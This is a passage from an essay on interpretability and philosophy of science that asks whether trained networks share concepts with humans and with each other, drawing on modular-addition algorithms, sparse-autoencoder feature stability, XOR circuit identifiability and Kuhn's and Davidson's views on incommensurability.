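The correlations are weaker evidence of a shared internal account than they look, because a run's activations add up to its predicted acceleration, and all accurate runs predict the same acceleration. Suppose one run on the spring used only the Hamiltonian formula and another used only the Lagrangian one. The contributions in each would add up to −x, so the main combinations would correlate perfectly even though the runs used different theories. Fu and colleagues report in an appendix that in the simpler systems the main combination is mostly the true acceleration.

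The result is slightly informative, because a run could have had a different main combination if it had used large terms that cancelled each other out. But training penalised large activations, which discourages such terms.

The count of Hamiltonian runs has a similar problem. When kinetic energy is ½y², S_yy is 1 and S_xy is 0, so the two formulas become −S_x and S_x. A network can switch between them by reversing the sign of V inside S and the sign of one weight, without changing any prediction. The 90% agreement on the spring and pendulum is therefore agreement about a sign convention. The physics favours neither sign, and chance would give about 50%, so something in the training must favour one.

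The shift towards the Lagrangian means more, at least for the harder systems. In a double pendulum, the momentum of each arm depends on the velocities of both, so the Hamiltonian formula fails if we put in velocities where it needs momenta. Fu and colleagues supplied velocities. They acknowledge that their coordinates "forbid the Hamiltonian expression to achieve low loss", and suggest letting the network learn its own coordinates. As it stands, the runs abandoned a formula that didn't fit the new data, which is how evidence breaks an ordinary transient tie. We don't know which formulation they would favour if both fitted. (For the relativistic spring, both formulas give the same acceleration with the energies that Fu and colleagues use, which explains the nearly equal scores.)

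They also conclude that classical mechanics has no third description, at least within their 172 terms. But people chose those terms with the two known descriptions in mind. A Martian whose theory consisted of hundreds of pages of numerical relationships could not write it down in this format. Even with these terms, the runs didn't fully converge, since those that began with harder systems relied more on terms containing S_x and y. The experiment illustrates well how new evidence narrows a list of theories that people have already drawn up, but it provides little evidence about whether a network without the list would arrive at anything like energy.

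*Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) comes closer to that question. It examines world models, which are networks that learn to predict how an environment will change. The method searches inside a network for a quantity that stays constant during each trajectory. The quantity it found had correlations with energy of 0.967 to 0.975 in three separately trained networks and 0.170 to 0.908 in six untrained networks.

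The untrained networks provide a control that the correlations between MASS runs lacked. They show that the search can sometimes extract something close to energy from a network that has learned nothing, so a single high correlation would be weak evidence that training produced the match. The consistency of the trained networks is better evidence, although the paper calls the comparison only suggestive because it includes so few networks.

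### Adding with a clock

Modular addition is addition that starts again from zero on reaching some number n, called the modulus. On a clock face n is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. Modular addition is a useful test of whether separately trained networks learn the same method, because several methods work and researchers can check every possible sum.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one small transformer did modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named that transformer's method the clock algorithm and found a second method in similar networks. They used a modulus of 59, but an example with 12 is easier to follow.

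The clock algorithm places each number on a circle at 30 degrees per hour, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The network stores these as the points (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1), which are the cosine and sine of each angle. It then adds the angles A and B using the formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

This gives (0.87, 0.5), the point at 30°, or one o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer by how close its angle is to 30°, and 1 gets the highest score.

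The middle step multiplies quantities that come from different inputs. Transformers can do this with attention, the mechanism that controls how much information passes from one input position to another. Zhong and colleagues also trained a version with attention fixed at a constant value. This version can't multiply this way, but it learned to add just as accurately.

### Adding with a pizza

The second method, the pizza algorithm, starts with the same circle but averages the two points. The average of (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1) is about (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, which is again one o'clock.

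This works for other pairs too. The average of 0 and 1 also lies at 15°. The average of 5 and 8 lies at 195°, which doubles to 390°, the same direction as 30°. The averages of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre. The points closest to each line form two opposite slices, which gives the method its name.

The network can double the angle without multiplying inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. For the average, this gives a horizontal coordinate of 0.25 − 0.07 = 0.18. The same calculation with the circle turned by 45° gives a vertical coordinate of about 0.09. The point (0.18, 0.09) lies at about 27°, and the nearest hour is 1.

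The clock method always gives the right answer a score of 1, while the pizza method's score for it is the distance from the circle's centre to the average of the two numbers' positions. That distance shrinks as the numbers get further apart on the circle.

| Sum (answer 1) | Angle between the numbers | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 30° | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 | 90° | 1.00 | 0.71 |
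| 10 + 3 | 150° | 1.00 | 0.26 |

The pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The averages for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are both at the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The networks therefore use several circles that arrange the numbers differently, so that numbers far apart on one may be close on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention network to one circle, it got 33% of sums right. With three circles, it got 91% right.

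On a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in this network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the influence of attention and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock. They also found many networks that fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged numbers in circles by their test, and at most 12% of the deeper ones did.

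### Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the two methods Zhong and colleagues described are versions of a more abstract method based on the Chinese remainder theorem. If so, Zhong and colleagues' result is not the clear counterexample to universality that it seemed to be.

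The theorem lets us replace one large modulus with smaller ones. To find 10 + 3 with a modulus of 12, we can use remainders after division by 3 and by 4. When divided by 3, 10 and 3 leave remainders of 1 and 0, so their sum leaves a remainder of 1 and the answer must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. When divided by 4, they leave remainders of 2 and 3, which add up to 5, so their sum leaves a remainder of 1 and the answer must be 1, 5 or 9. The answer is 1, the only number on both lists.

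This can't work exactly for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version, which replaces numbers that have the same remainder with numbers that are close together on a circle. For example, one circle in Zhong and colleagues' pizza network puts consecutive numbers 17 places apart. The numbers closest to 0 on that circle are 7 and 52, followed by 14 and 45. On a second circle, where consecutive numbers are 3 places apart, the closest are 20 and 39, followed by 19 and 40. If the answer is within two places of 0 on both circles, it must be 0, because the two lists share no numbers. Neurons in trained networks respond to about half of a circle, most strongly in the middle of that half, so a network has to combine evidence from several circles.

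The clock and the pizza both fit this template because each finds roughly where the answer lies on several circles. McCracken and colleagues compare them to programs that search a network of connections in the same order but store their lists differently.

This description is general, but it makes predictions that would fail for a network that had memorised every sum. McCracken and colleagues proved that a number of circles proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer from the others, and the number that trained networks used grew roughly logarithmically. When the modulus was 66, a composite number, networks more often used circles that give exact remainders.

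Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't occur naturally. They grouped the neurons that use the same circle and examined the shape formed by each group's inputs over all possible sums. If a network had added the angles at this stage, the shape would be a circle. It was a filled disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts, in both trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, the clock and the pizza. Hundreds of other networks gave similar results.

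This shows that the two designs start in much the same way, but they still differ in their outputs. Zhong and colleagues found that the pizza network's final scores depended much more on the distance between the two numbers than the other network's did. Later stages could reduce that dependence even if both networks began with a disc.

A fourth design, which receives the two numbers side by side without first adding or averaging them, produced a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A torus records the position of each number separately, so we can calculate the disc from it by averaging. We can't calculate the torus from the disc, because 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same position on the disc but different positions on the torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reasonably regard the disc as a simplified version of one universal shape, but we can translate in only one direction, as was the case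 when Bob's variable contained more information than Alice's.

Two papers support the view that separately trained networks arrive at the same general method. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks as taking a majority vote among periodic signals, which resembles combining evidence from several circles. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rule, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. Every rule that led to correct sums on new cases produced the same kind of periodic calculation, and none produced the pizza method. This may be because their networks received the two numbers side by side.

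Although the networks shared an algorithm, the training rules spread the calculation over very different numbers of neurons. The standard rule effectively used about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer, while a modified rule, which gave each neuron a training signal of equal size, used about 254. The networks that used fewer neurons later learned subtraction about twice as fast, but those that used more were less affected when Sager and colleagues deleted neurons.

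Whether these networks agree thus depends on how detailed a comparison we make, and the same would be true of larger networks. Modular addition may also make agreement unusually easy, because its numbers form a circle and periodic functions suit a circle well. Concepts like "mammal" or "debt" have no such exact structure, so the fact that networks converge on circles for modular addition gives little reason to expect them to represent these concepts in the same way.

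### Unfamiliar variables for a double pendulum

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, gave their system only video, without any variables or candidate terms. One network compressed pairs of frames into a list of numbers and reconstructed the frames from it. The researchers estimated how many independent quantities the list contained, and a second network compressed the list to that many numbers.

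Physicists describe a double pendulum with four variables, the angle and angular velocity of each arm. A program developed by Hod Lipson and his colleagues estimated the number at 4.7, which Lipson called "close enough" (Columbia Engineering, 2022). For a physical system that nobody understood, the researchers would not have known whether to round up or down. The program then learned four variables, two of which roughly matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but found no good match. Each time they restarted the program, it produced the same number of variables, but the variables were different.

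Columbia Engineering announced this under the headline "Roboticists Discover Alternative Physics". The results don't support that description, because variables can look strange individually and still contain the familiar ones between them. Take a single pendulum making small swings, with angle θ and angular velocity ω, in units that make its equations

dθ/dt = ω and dω/dt = −θ.

Suppose a network stores the angular velocity ω and the quantity u = θ + ω², where θ is the angle. Neither θ nor ω alone would match u well, but we can recover θ as u − ω². The new pair predicts the same motion, so it describes the same physics in different coordinates. The same may be true of the double pendulum. The team was confident that its four variables were a valid set because they gave good predictions. If four variables are enough to reconstruct pairs of frames, they must also determine the angles and angular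 velocities, since we can work those out from the frames.

The new coordinates are less convenient, though. In terms of u and ω, the equations are

du/dt = ω − 2uω + 2ω³ and dω/dt = ω² − u.

Later researchers used this kind of difference to guide their choice of variables. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) found that variables learned without constraints gave a disorganised picture of the motion, while requiring smoothness gave orderly trajectories. In *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition* (2024), Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson favoured variables that change smoothly and follow simple equations. The resulting variables were closer to the ones physicists use than those found by Chen and colleagues' method.

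The smoothness and simplicity criteria select variables close to the usual ones without mentioning angles, which is some evidence that the usual variables are more than a human habit. But people chose these criteria, partly because familiar physical variables meet them. A learner whose criteria didn't favor simple equations would have no basis for selecting θ over u.

Agreement between runs depends on the method as well as the data. *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy* (2026) reports ten runs on each of several systems, in which one method recovered very similar equations every time. On the same data, an older method that also looks for short equations gave qualitatively different ones from run to run.

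*Physics from Video* (2026) analyses mathematically what a video can determine about a single moving quantity, such as the displacement of a damped spring. The learned variable may be an unknown smooth distortion of the true one, but under certain conditions the video still determines the damping and stiffness coefficients. One condition is that the learned variable has a consistent relation to the true one, which is hard to verify from the pixels, according to the paper. If these conditions hold, separate training runs could recover the same law even if they learn different variables.

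### Larger networks

Chen and colleagues' system had compact variables because its designers compressed everything into a few. Networks trained on more varied material may not have them. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that large video networks spread information about motion across many dimensions, and warns that compact state variables are "not guaranteed".

Working out the full algorithms of two large networks just to compare them is also impractical. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test that doesn't require stating either algorithm. They alter parts of a network that play no role in the task to produce variants that use the same method. If a second network also uses that method, its internal states should resemble the first network's about as closely as the variants' do. The score runs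 from 0, when this comparison always distinguishes the second network from the variants, to 1, when it never does.

They first tried it on networks they had built by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four designs sorted the list and two counted duplicates. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting designs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting designs.

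They then tested two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families, but 0.13 between them. Earlier researchers who examined the models by hand had also found that each family had one mechanism and that the two mechanisms differed.

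This is better evidence of real variety than the different variables in Chen and colleagues' runs, because the test excludes differences that a linear translation would remove. But the families differ in design and training text, so the result doesn't show that the same data would lead similar networks to different methods. Different methods also don't imply different concepts. Both families might represent which name has already appeared twice, for instance, but use that information differently. To find out, researchers would have to determine what the internal states represent. The test itself relies on earlier judgements about which parts of each network matter for the task.

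## Whether the concepts inside a single network can be uniquely identified

Comparing a network's concepts with ours assumes that researchers can identify the network's concepts. Several explanations might summarise the same weights equally well, even though researchers seem better placed than physicists because they can observe everything inside a network. They can read every weight, record every neuron, and change any part and run the network again, but a list of weights isn't an explanation.

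Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability pick out a single explanation. They used networks small enough for a computer to search all, or nearly all, of the possible explanations.

### Explaining a network that computes XOR

Méloux and colleagues' main example is XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. One way to compute it is to check whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether both are (AND), then output 1 if the OR is true and the AND is false. In their usage, an explanation of a network gives an algorithm like this and specifies which neurons carry out each step.

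A made-up network with two hidden neurons is enough to show their tests. For inputs A and B, let

h₁ = A + B
h₂ = A + B − 0.5, or 0 if that is negative
output = 3h₁ − 4h₂, which we read as 1 if it is above 0.5 and as 0 otherwise.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one is 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

A circuit is a part of a network that connects its inputs to its outputs. Researchers test a circuit by deleting the rest of the network and checking whether the outputs stay the same. This network fails if we delete either neuron or any connection, so its only working circuit is the whole network.

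We then interpret the circuit with a mapping that assigns activations to 0 or 1. Suppose we count h₁ as 1 when it is at least 1, and h₂ as 1 only when it is 1.5. Then h₁ computes OR, h₂ computes AND, and the output is 1 when the OR is true and the AND is false. This mapping is consistent, meaning that running the network and then translating its state gives the same result as translating first and then following the algorithm.

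But we could also count h₁ as 1 only when it reaches 2, and h₂ as 1 when it is at least 0.5. Now h₁ computes AND and h₂ computes OR. This mapping is also consistent, although it reverses the roles of the two neurons. Similarly, a neuron in one of the networks that Méloux and colleagues trained could be read as computing "not both" or "neither", depending on the threshold they chose.

An interchange intervention is a stricter test. We run the network on one pair of inputs, but replace one neuron's activation with the value it has for another pair. In the made-up network, suppose the inputs are 1 and 0, and we set h₁ to 2, its value when both inputs are 1. The output becomes 3 × 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 4, which we read as 1. If h₁ computes OR, the output should be 1, because OR is true for both pairs. If h₁ computes AND, the swap changes AND from false to true, and the output should become 0. So the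 second mapping fails, while the first predicts the result of every such swap.

### How many explanations passed

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. They first searched for circuits and found 85 that worked perfectly alone. These had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in all. They then took two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for places in the network where each might be. This search still found 159 mappings with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

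Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which a search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, probably because a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity.

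These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. An appendix lists four formulas that passed for one network. Two of them, "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", are equivalent. A neuron that signals "not both" in the first formula signals "both" in the second, with 0 and 1 exchanged, much as Quine exchanged "electron" and "molecule". Other differences are harder to dismiss. For the first formula, either of two neurons could be the one that computes OR, so the explanations disagree about where the computation happens.

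Méloux and colleagues compare their results to contrastive underdetermination and give Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics as an example, although the spring showed how closely those two can match. The comparison is also imperfect because rival theories of light disagree about something nobody can see, whereas people explaining one of these networks can agree about all its weights and activations and still disagree about which simpler description captures how it works. A further experiment might settle that disagreement, as the swap did for the made-up network, but sometimes there may be no fact about which description is right.

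### Splitting activity into features

Researchers can't search exhaustively through the explanations of a language model. They often begin by looking for its concepts, which rarely correspond to single neurons, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to separate them. It takes the activity h at some point in the language model, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and approximates it as

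h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ.

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each z measures how strongly that feature is active. There are usually far more features than numbers in h, but training allows only a few to be active at a time. Researchers then read the passages of text that activate a feature most strongly and guess what the feature stands for.

If a language model had one natural set of features, two sparse autoencoders trained on it should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, varying only their random starting weights. They matched features across the two autoencoders to get the best overall fit, and counted a feature as shared if its direction was similar enough to its match's. For Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight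 billion parameters, only 30% of about 131,000 features were shared. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but its nearest counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to small groups of letters inside longer words. An older type of autoencoder gave more repeatable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of the features the model truly uses.

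Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether features could be basic units, which would have to be unique, complete and indivisible. When they added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one, some improved its approximation, so the smaller one's set of features had been incomplete. For instance, an autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", while an autoencoder with 768 had no similar feature.

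Larger autoencoders can also learn different features from smaller ones, rather than only adding those the smaller ones missed. Suppose a network represents pictures of circles, squares and triangles in red, green or blue. Six features are enough, one for each shape and colour, and every picture activates two of them. An autoencoder with nine features could instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and each picture would activate only one. Training rewards having few active features, so it favours the nine combinations if the autoencoder is large enough.

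Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the features of the first. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The breakdown is approximate, because the second autoencoder captured only about 55% of the variation among the original features. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the number of features to suit the task. The absence of a feature matching one of our concepts is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concept. For example, an autoencoder with nine features has none for "blue", but grouping three of them recovers it.

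### What stays the same between runs

Later work suggests that the variation between autoencoders is less arbitrary than it appears from the low percentages. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the language model GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. About 52% of the features reappeared in nearly every run, and about 10% in almost none. (Their autoencoders had about 16,000 features each, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller autoencoders agree more.) The stable features carried most of the information that GPT-2 needs to predict the next word. The unstable ones mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words, and removing them did little harm.

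The unstable features also lay in much the same region of activity space each time, even though their individual directions changed. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features and squeezed 20 of them into a plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 almost every time. They also found the plane, but divided it up differently in each run, much as the psychologist could rotate "verbal" and "numerical" ability into another pair. In such cases researchers can identify the region but not the separate concepts within it. The artificial data show that this mechanism is possible, but it may not explain every unstable feature in GPT-2.

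More training removes some of the instability. In the main experiment, the share of unstable features fell at first but levelled off at about 8%. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With 5 million tokens, an autoencoder approximated the activity of the language model Gemma-2-2B nearly as well as the reference did, but strictly matched only 2% of the reference's features. With 50 million, it matched 29%. A good approximation is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. The paper also proves that the features will eventually agree as the data grow, but the proof assumes that there is a single best set of features and that training finds it.

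### Two accounts of how networks combine shuffles

Researchers can also disagree about the same kind of network even when the random seed stays the same. The best-documented case is networks that learn to combine permutations. A permutation of five items is a way of reordering them, like a shuffle of five cards, and there are 120 such permutations. The network receives two permutations and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other.

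Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks use matrices. We can write each shuffle as a five-by-five grid of zeros and ones that records where every card goes, and multiplying two grids gives the grid for the combined shuffle. The network would then give each possible answer a score based on how well its grid matches the product. The usual measure of the match, the trace, counts the cards that the candidate sends to the right place. (A more compact matrix that the networks often use changes this score only by a constant.)

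Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and found no sign that it multiplied matrices. They argued that its neurons test simpler facts, such as whether the first card ends up last. If the first shuffle moves that card to third place, it ends up last only when the second shuffle moves the third card to the end. A neuron for this test gives the first shuffle a number (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4) that depends only on where that shuffle puts the first card. It gives the second shuffle the negative of the number for the place whose card that shuffle moves to the end. The two numbers add up to zero exactly when the places match.

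The neuron responds the same way to all 24 shuffles that put the first card in a given place, a set mathematicians call a coset. There are 25 possible pairings of a card with a final place, and knowing which ones are true identifies the shuffle. If the network scores each candidate shuffle by how many of the true pairings it contains, the score is again the number of cards in the right place. Both accounts therefore predict the same pattern of scores, so finding that pattern wouldn't show which is right.

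Stander and colleagues looked for evidence that could distinguish the coset account from the matrix account. The neurons in their network output zero when the sum of the two numbers is negative, so the network needs a second neuron with reversed signs to detect those cases. If the coset account is right, letting each neuron output the absolute value of the sum should reduce the network's error. It did, and the matrix account gave no reason to expect this.

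Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each side had described something real but neither had explained how the neurons work together. In the most common case, the compact matrices act on four-dimensional space and rearrange five evenly spaced points among themselves. With four cards, there are four such points, at the corners of a tetrahedron. A neuron assigns each shuffle a number that depends on where the shuffle's matrix sends one of these points. These numbers are therefore combinations of the matrix's entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had noticed, and are equal for all the shuffles in a coset, as Stander and colleagues had noticed.

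Wu and colleagues also doubted that the earlier experiments had tested the coset account severely enough. They repeated the experiments on a network for which they knew that account couldn't hold, and got results in the same direction. As a harder test, they proposed that if we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. Using their own explanation, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks they trained, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. They could guarantee no accuracy using the coset account, though that may be because they turned it into a proof too pessimistically.

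Their own account covered only about half the networks, and many of the others departed from it in specific ways. They used the failed proofs to work out where to look for these departures. The original disagreement was therefore between two incomplete explanations that the evidence could not yet decide between. Reaching this point took years of work on networks with a single hidden layer.

### Finding explanations where there is nothing to explain

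In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Under a common method of analysis, parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The method tested many locations without allowing for the fact that some would pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining networks can fail in a similar way.

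Its demonstration uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights and no training. A simple classifier could still predict better than chance, from the model's activity, whether a film review was favourable. This is possible because even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives. Being able to read a concept from a network's activity therefore doesn't show that the network has learned the concept.

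One safeguard, as in the search for energy inside world models, is to repeat the analysis on an untrained network. When Gerasimov and colleagues did this with GPT-2, most of the stable features vanished, although those that remained could still be given convincing descriptions. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained networks, but only in ones that happened to compute a logic gate correctly. Those explanations may be true, since a network that computes XOR by chance must still have some mechanism for computing it.

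Random controls don't help when several explanations fit a trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two reasons why several might fit. Sometimes there is too little evidence to choose among them, as when many classifiers fit the same recorded activity. Limiting how complicated an explanation may be can then help. In other cases the network has several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. If a researcher disables one and the behaviour continues, this doesn't show that the network wasn't using it. More precise interventions are more useful here than a preference for simpler explanations. In the XOR networks, Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuits wouldn't single out one explanation.

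### Stricter tests, and whether usefulness is enough

Some researchers would accept several explanations as long as each is useful. Méloux and colleagues mention a dispute in which critics warned that an intervention might work by activating a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Defenders of the method replied, among other things, that its explanations still let people predict and control the network. That is a good answer if the aim is to make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests, but a poor one if the aim is to learn whether the network uses the same concepts as we do, because two equally useful explanations might attribute different concepts to it.

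Usefulness in one setting may not carry over to another. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of claim about a network that refuses some requests: that its activity predicts when it refuses, that changing this activity makes it refuse more often, and that a particular change would have made it refuse a particular request it granted. Evidence for each claim doesn't establish the next, and even a successful change doesn't show that researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal. By this standard, a sparse autoencoder's success at approximating activity is only the weakest kind of evidence.

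Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which explanations their evidence can't distinguish. They don't expect evidence to single out one explanation in every case. For example, if the topic and tone of the texts in a dataset always change together, no method can determine from those texts whether a feature represents the topic or the tone. Texts in which only one of them changes might settle the question.

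Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that knowing a part matters is different from knowing what it does. When researchers suddenly silence one brain region in zebra finches, the birds stop singing normally, but they recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions that produce the song. Switching off part of a network can mislead in the same way. Hu and colleagues recommend working out in advance what different accounts of a part predict, then looking for what stays the same across random seeds and levels of description, such as the regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found.

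Sun and Toneva, whose test compares two networks without explaining either, treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. This principle would remove some of the apparent rivals. For example, "not both" and "both" with the labels exchanged would count as one explanation, though the two claims about which neuron computes OR could remain distinct.

Nobody has shown that this problem disappears in large models, and the features that change from one sparse autoencoder to the next suggest that some of it remains. It may still matter little there, because a language model can receive an enormous variety of text, which gives an explanation many more chances to fail than the four possible inputs of XOR. The number of explanations fell when networks learned several gates, which supports this idea a little. But larger networks also have more parts to which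 an explanation could refer, and this greatly increased the number of explanations in the XOR experiments. Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its final layers. Those layers had only three neurons each, however, so this was nearly another toy example.

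## How to tell an equally valid alternative from progress and from incommensurability

If researchers settled on one explanation of a network and found concepts in the network unlike ours, they would still have to decide whether those concepts were as good as ours, better, or impossible to state fully in our terms. The concepts might also be useless outside the network's training data.

Two accounts of the same subject are equally valid alternatives if they use different concepts but neither predicts or explains more than the other. One account is progress over another if it recovers the other's successes, at least approximately, and adds new ones. Incommensurability takes longer to define because Kuhn changed what he meant by it.

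### Kinds that cut across each other

In 1962 Kuhn used "incommensurable" for many differences between scientific traditions, including their concepts, methods and the problems their members thought worth solving. By 1990 he had narrowed it to differences in how people sort things into kinds. In *The Road Since Structure*, he says that two of a community's kinds may overlap only if one contains the other. Dogs and mammals overlap because every dog is a mammal, but nothing is both a dog and a cat. If explorers found an animal that was both, they would have to redraw part of the classification instead of just adding a word. Two vocabularies are incommensurable in any area where combining them would break this rule.

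One of Kuhn's examples of incommensurability is the term "planet". Ptolemy's planets included the sun and the moon but not the earth, while Copernicus's included the earth but not the sun or the moon. Mars is a planet in both systems, so the two kinds overlap without either containing the other. Kuhn concluded that nobody can use Ptolemy's kinds to express what Copernicus meant by "planets travel around the sun".

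Ptolemy's "planet" can be translated almost correctly as "heavenly body that moves against the background of fixed stars", but the translation needs a note about what else people believed. We count comets as heavenly bodies, whereas Aristotle's followers placed them in the upper air. Kuhn also allowed historians to borrow an old word if they keep it apart from their own science. We can call the sun and Mars "Ptolemaic planets", for example, as long as we don't expect them to behave alike just because they belong to the same group.

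Wang (2002), in *Taxonomy, truth-value gaps and incommensurability*, objects that Kuhn's notion of untranslatability is ill defined. This seems fair, since in the planet example we can say exactly which bodies each side means, but we can't use both groupings to generalise at once. Similarly, researchers could list every picture that activates some feature in a network and name the list, but the name would be little use as a translation unless it also let them predict which new pictures would activate the feature.

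Kuhn thought that different ways of sorting things suit different purposes, not that one could be true and another false. McDowell (2025) reads him as holding that we understand an old vocabulary by recognising the problems that people developed it to solve.

### Whether a scheme could be wholly untranslatable

Kuhn claimed that translation fails locally. Davidson (1973) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that a total failure of translation makes no sense. He began by identifying a conceptual scheme with a language, or with a set of languages that translate into each other. A wholly alien scheme would then be a language we couldn't translate any significant part of.

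To recognise an activity as speech, we have to credit the speaker with detailed beliefs and intentions. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must intend others to take them as believing it. It is hard to see how we could credit such specific beliefs to anyone whose words we couldn't translate. So any evidence that the activity was speech would also be evidence that we could translate it.

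Davidson considered a way round this. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. He replied that we would first have to know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian. If one of them seemed to tell us so, we would have to wonder whether we had translated their words correctly.

The argument applies to networks, with one difference. If researchers could match nothing inside a network with anything they understood, they would have no grounds for saying that it had alien concepts rather than just a mass of numerical rules. However, a network can also show that it has found something general by succeeding at new kinds of task, and researchers can check this without translating anything inside it. Such success can give them a reason to keep looking for alien concepts.

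Davidson also remarked that Kuhn describes past science very well in modern English. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn answers this kind of objection by separating translating a language from learning it. He agrees that a speaker of one language can, with enough effort and imagination, come to understand anything said in another. But he says that this speaker then has two languages and must always remember which one they are using.

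For example, Aristotle's followers thought that a thrown ball needs a force to keep it moving, while a falling stone and a spinning top do not. In Newton's physics all three are forced motions, and only motion in a straight line at constant speed is free of force. Students learn this from examples their teachers show them, not from a definition. Kuhn remembered a teacher who had slid a block of ice across a sheet of glass.

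Davidson's and Kuhn's positions are closer than they look. Davidson denied that translation could fail everywhere, and Kuhn agreed that two vocabularies must largely overlap, or nobody could use the shared part to learn the rest. They disagreed more about local failures. Davidson thought we can't sharply distinguish having different concepts from having different beliefs. This makes it difficult to interpret a network, because a feature that responds to whales and fish might stand for a concept we lack, or it might be our concept of a fish, applied to whales by mistake.

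### How progress is lopsided

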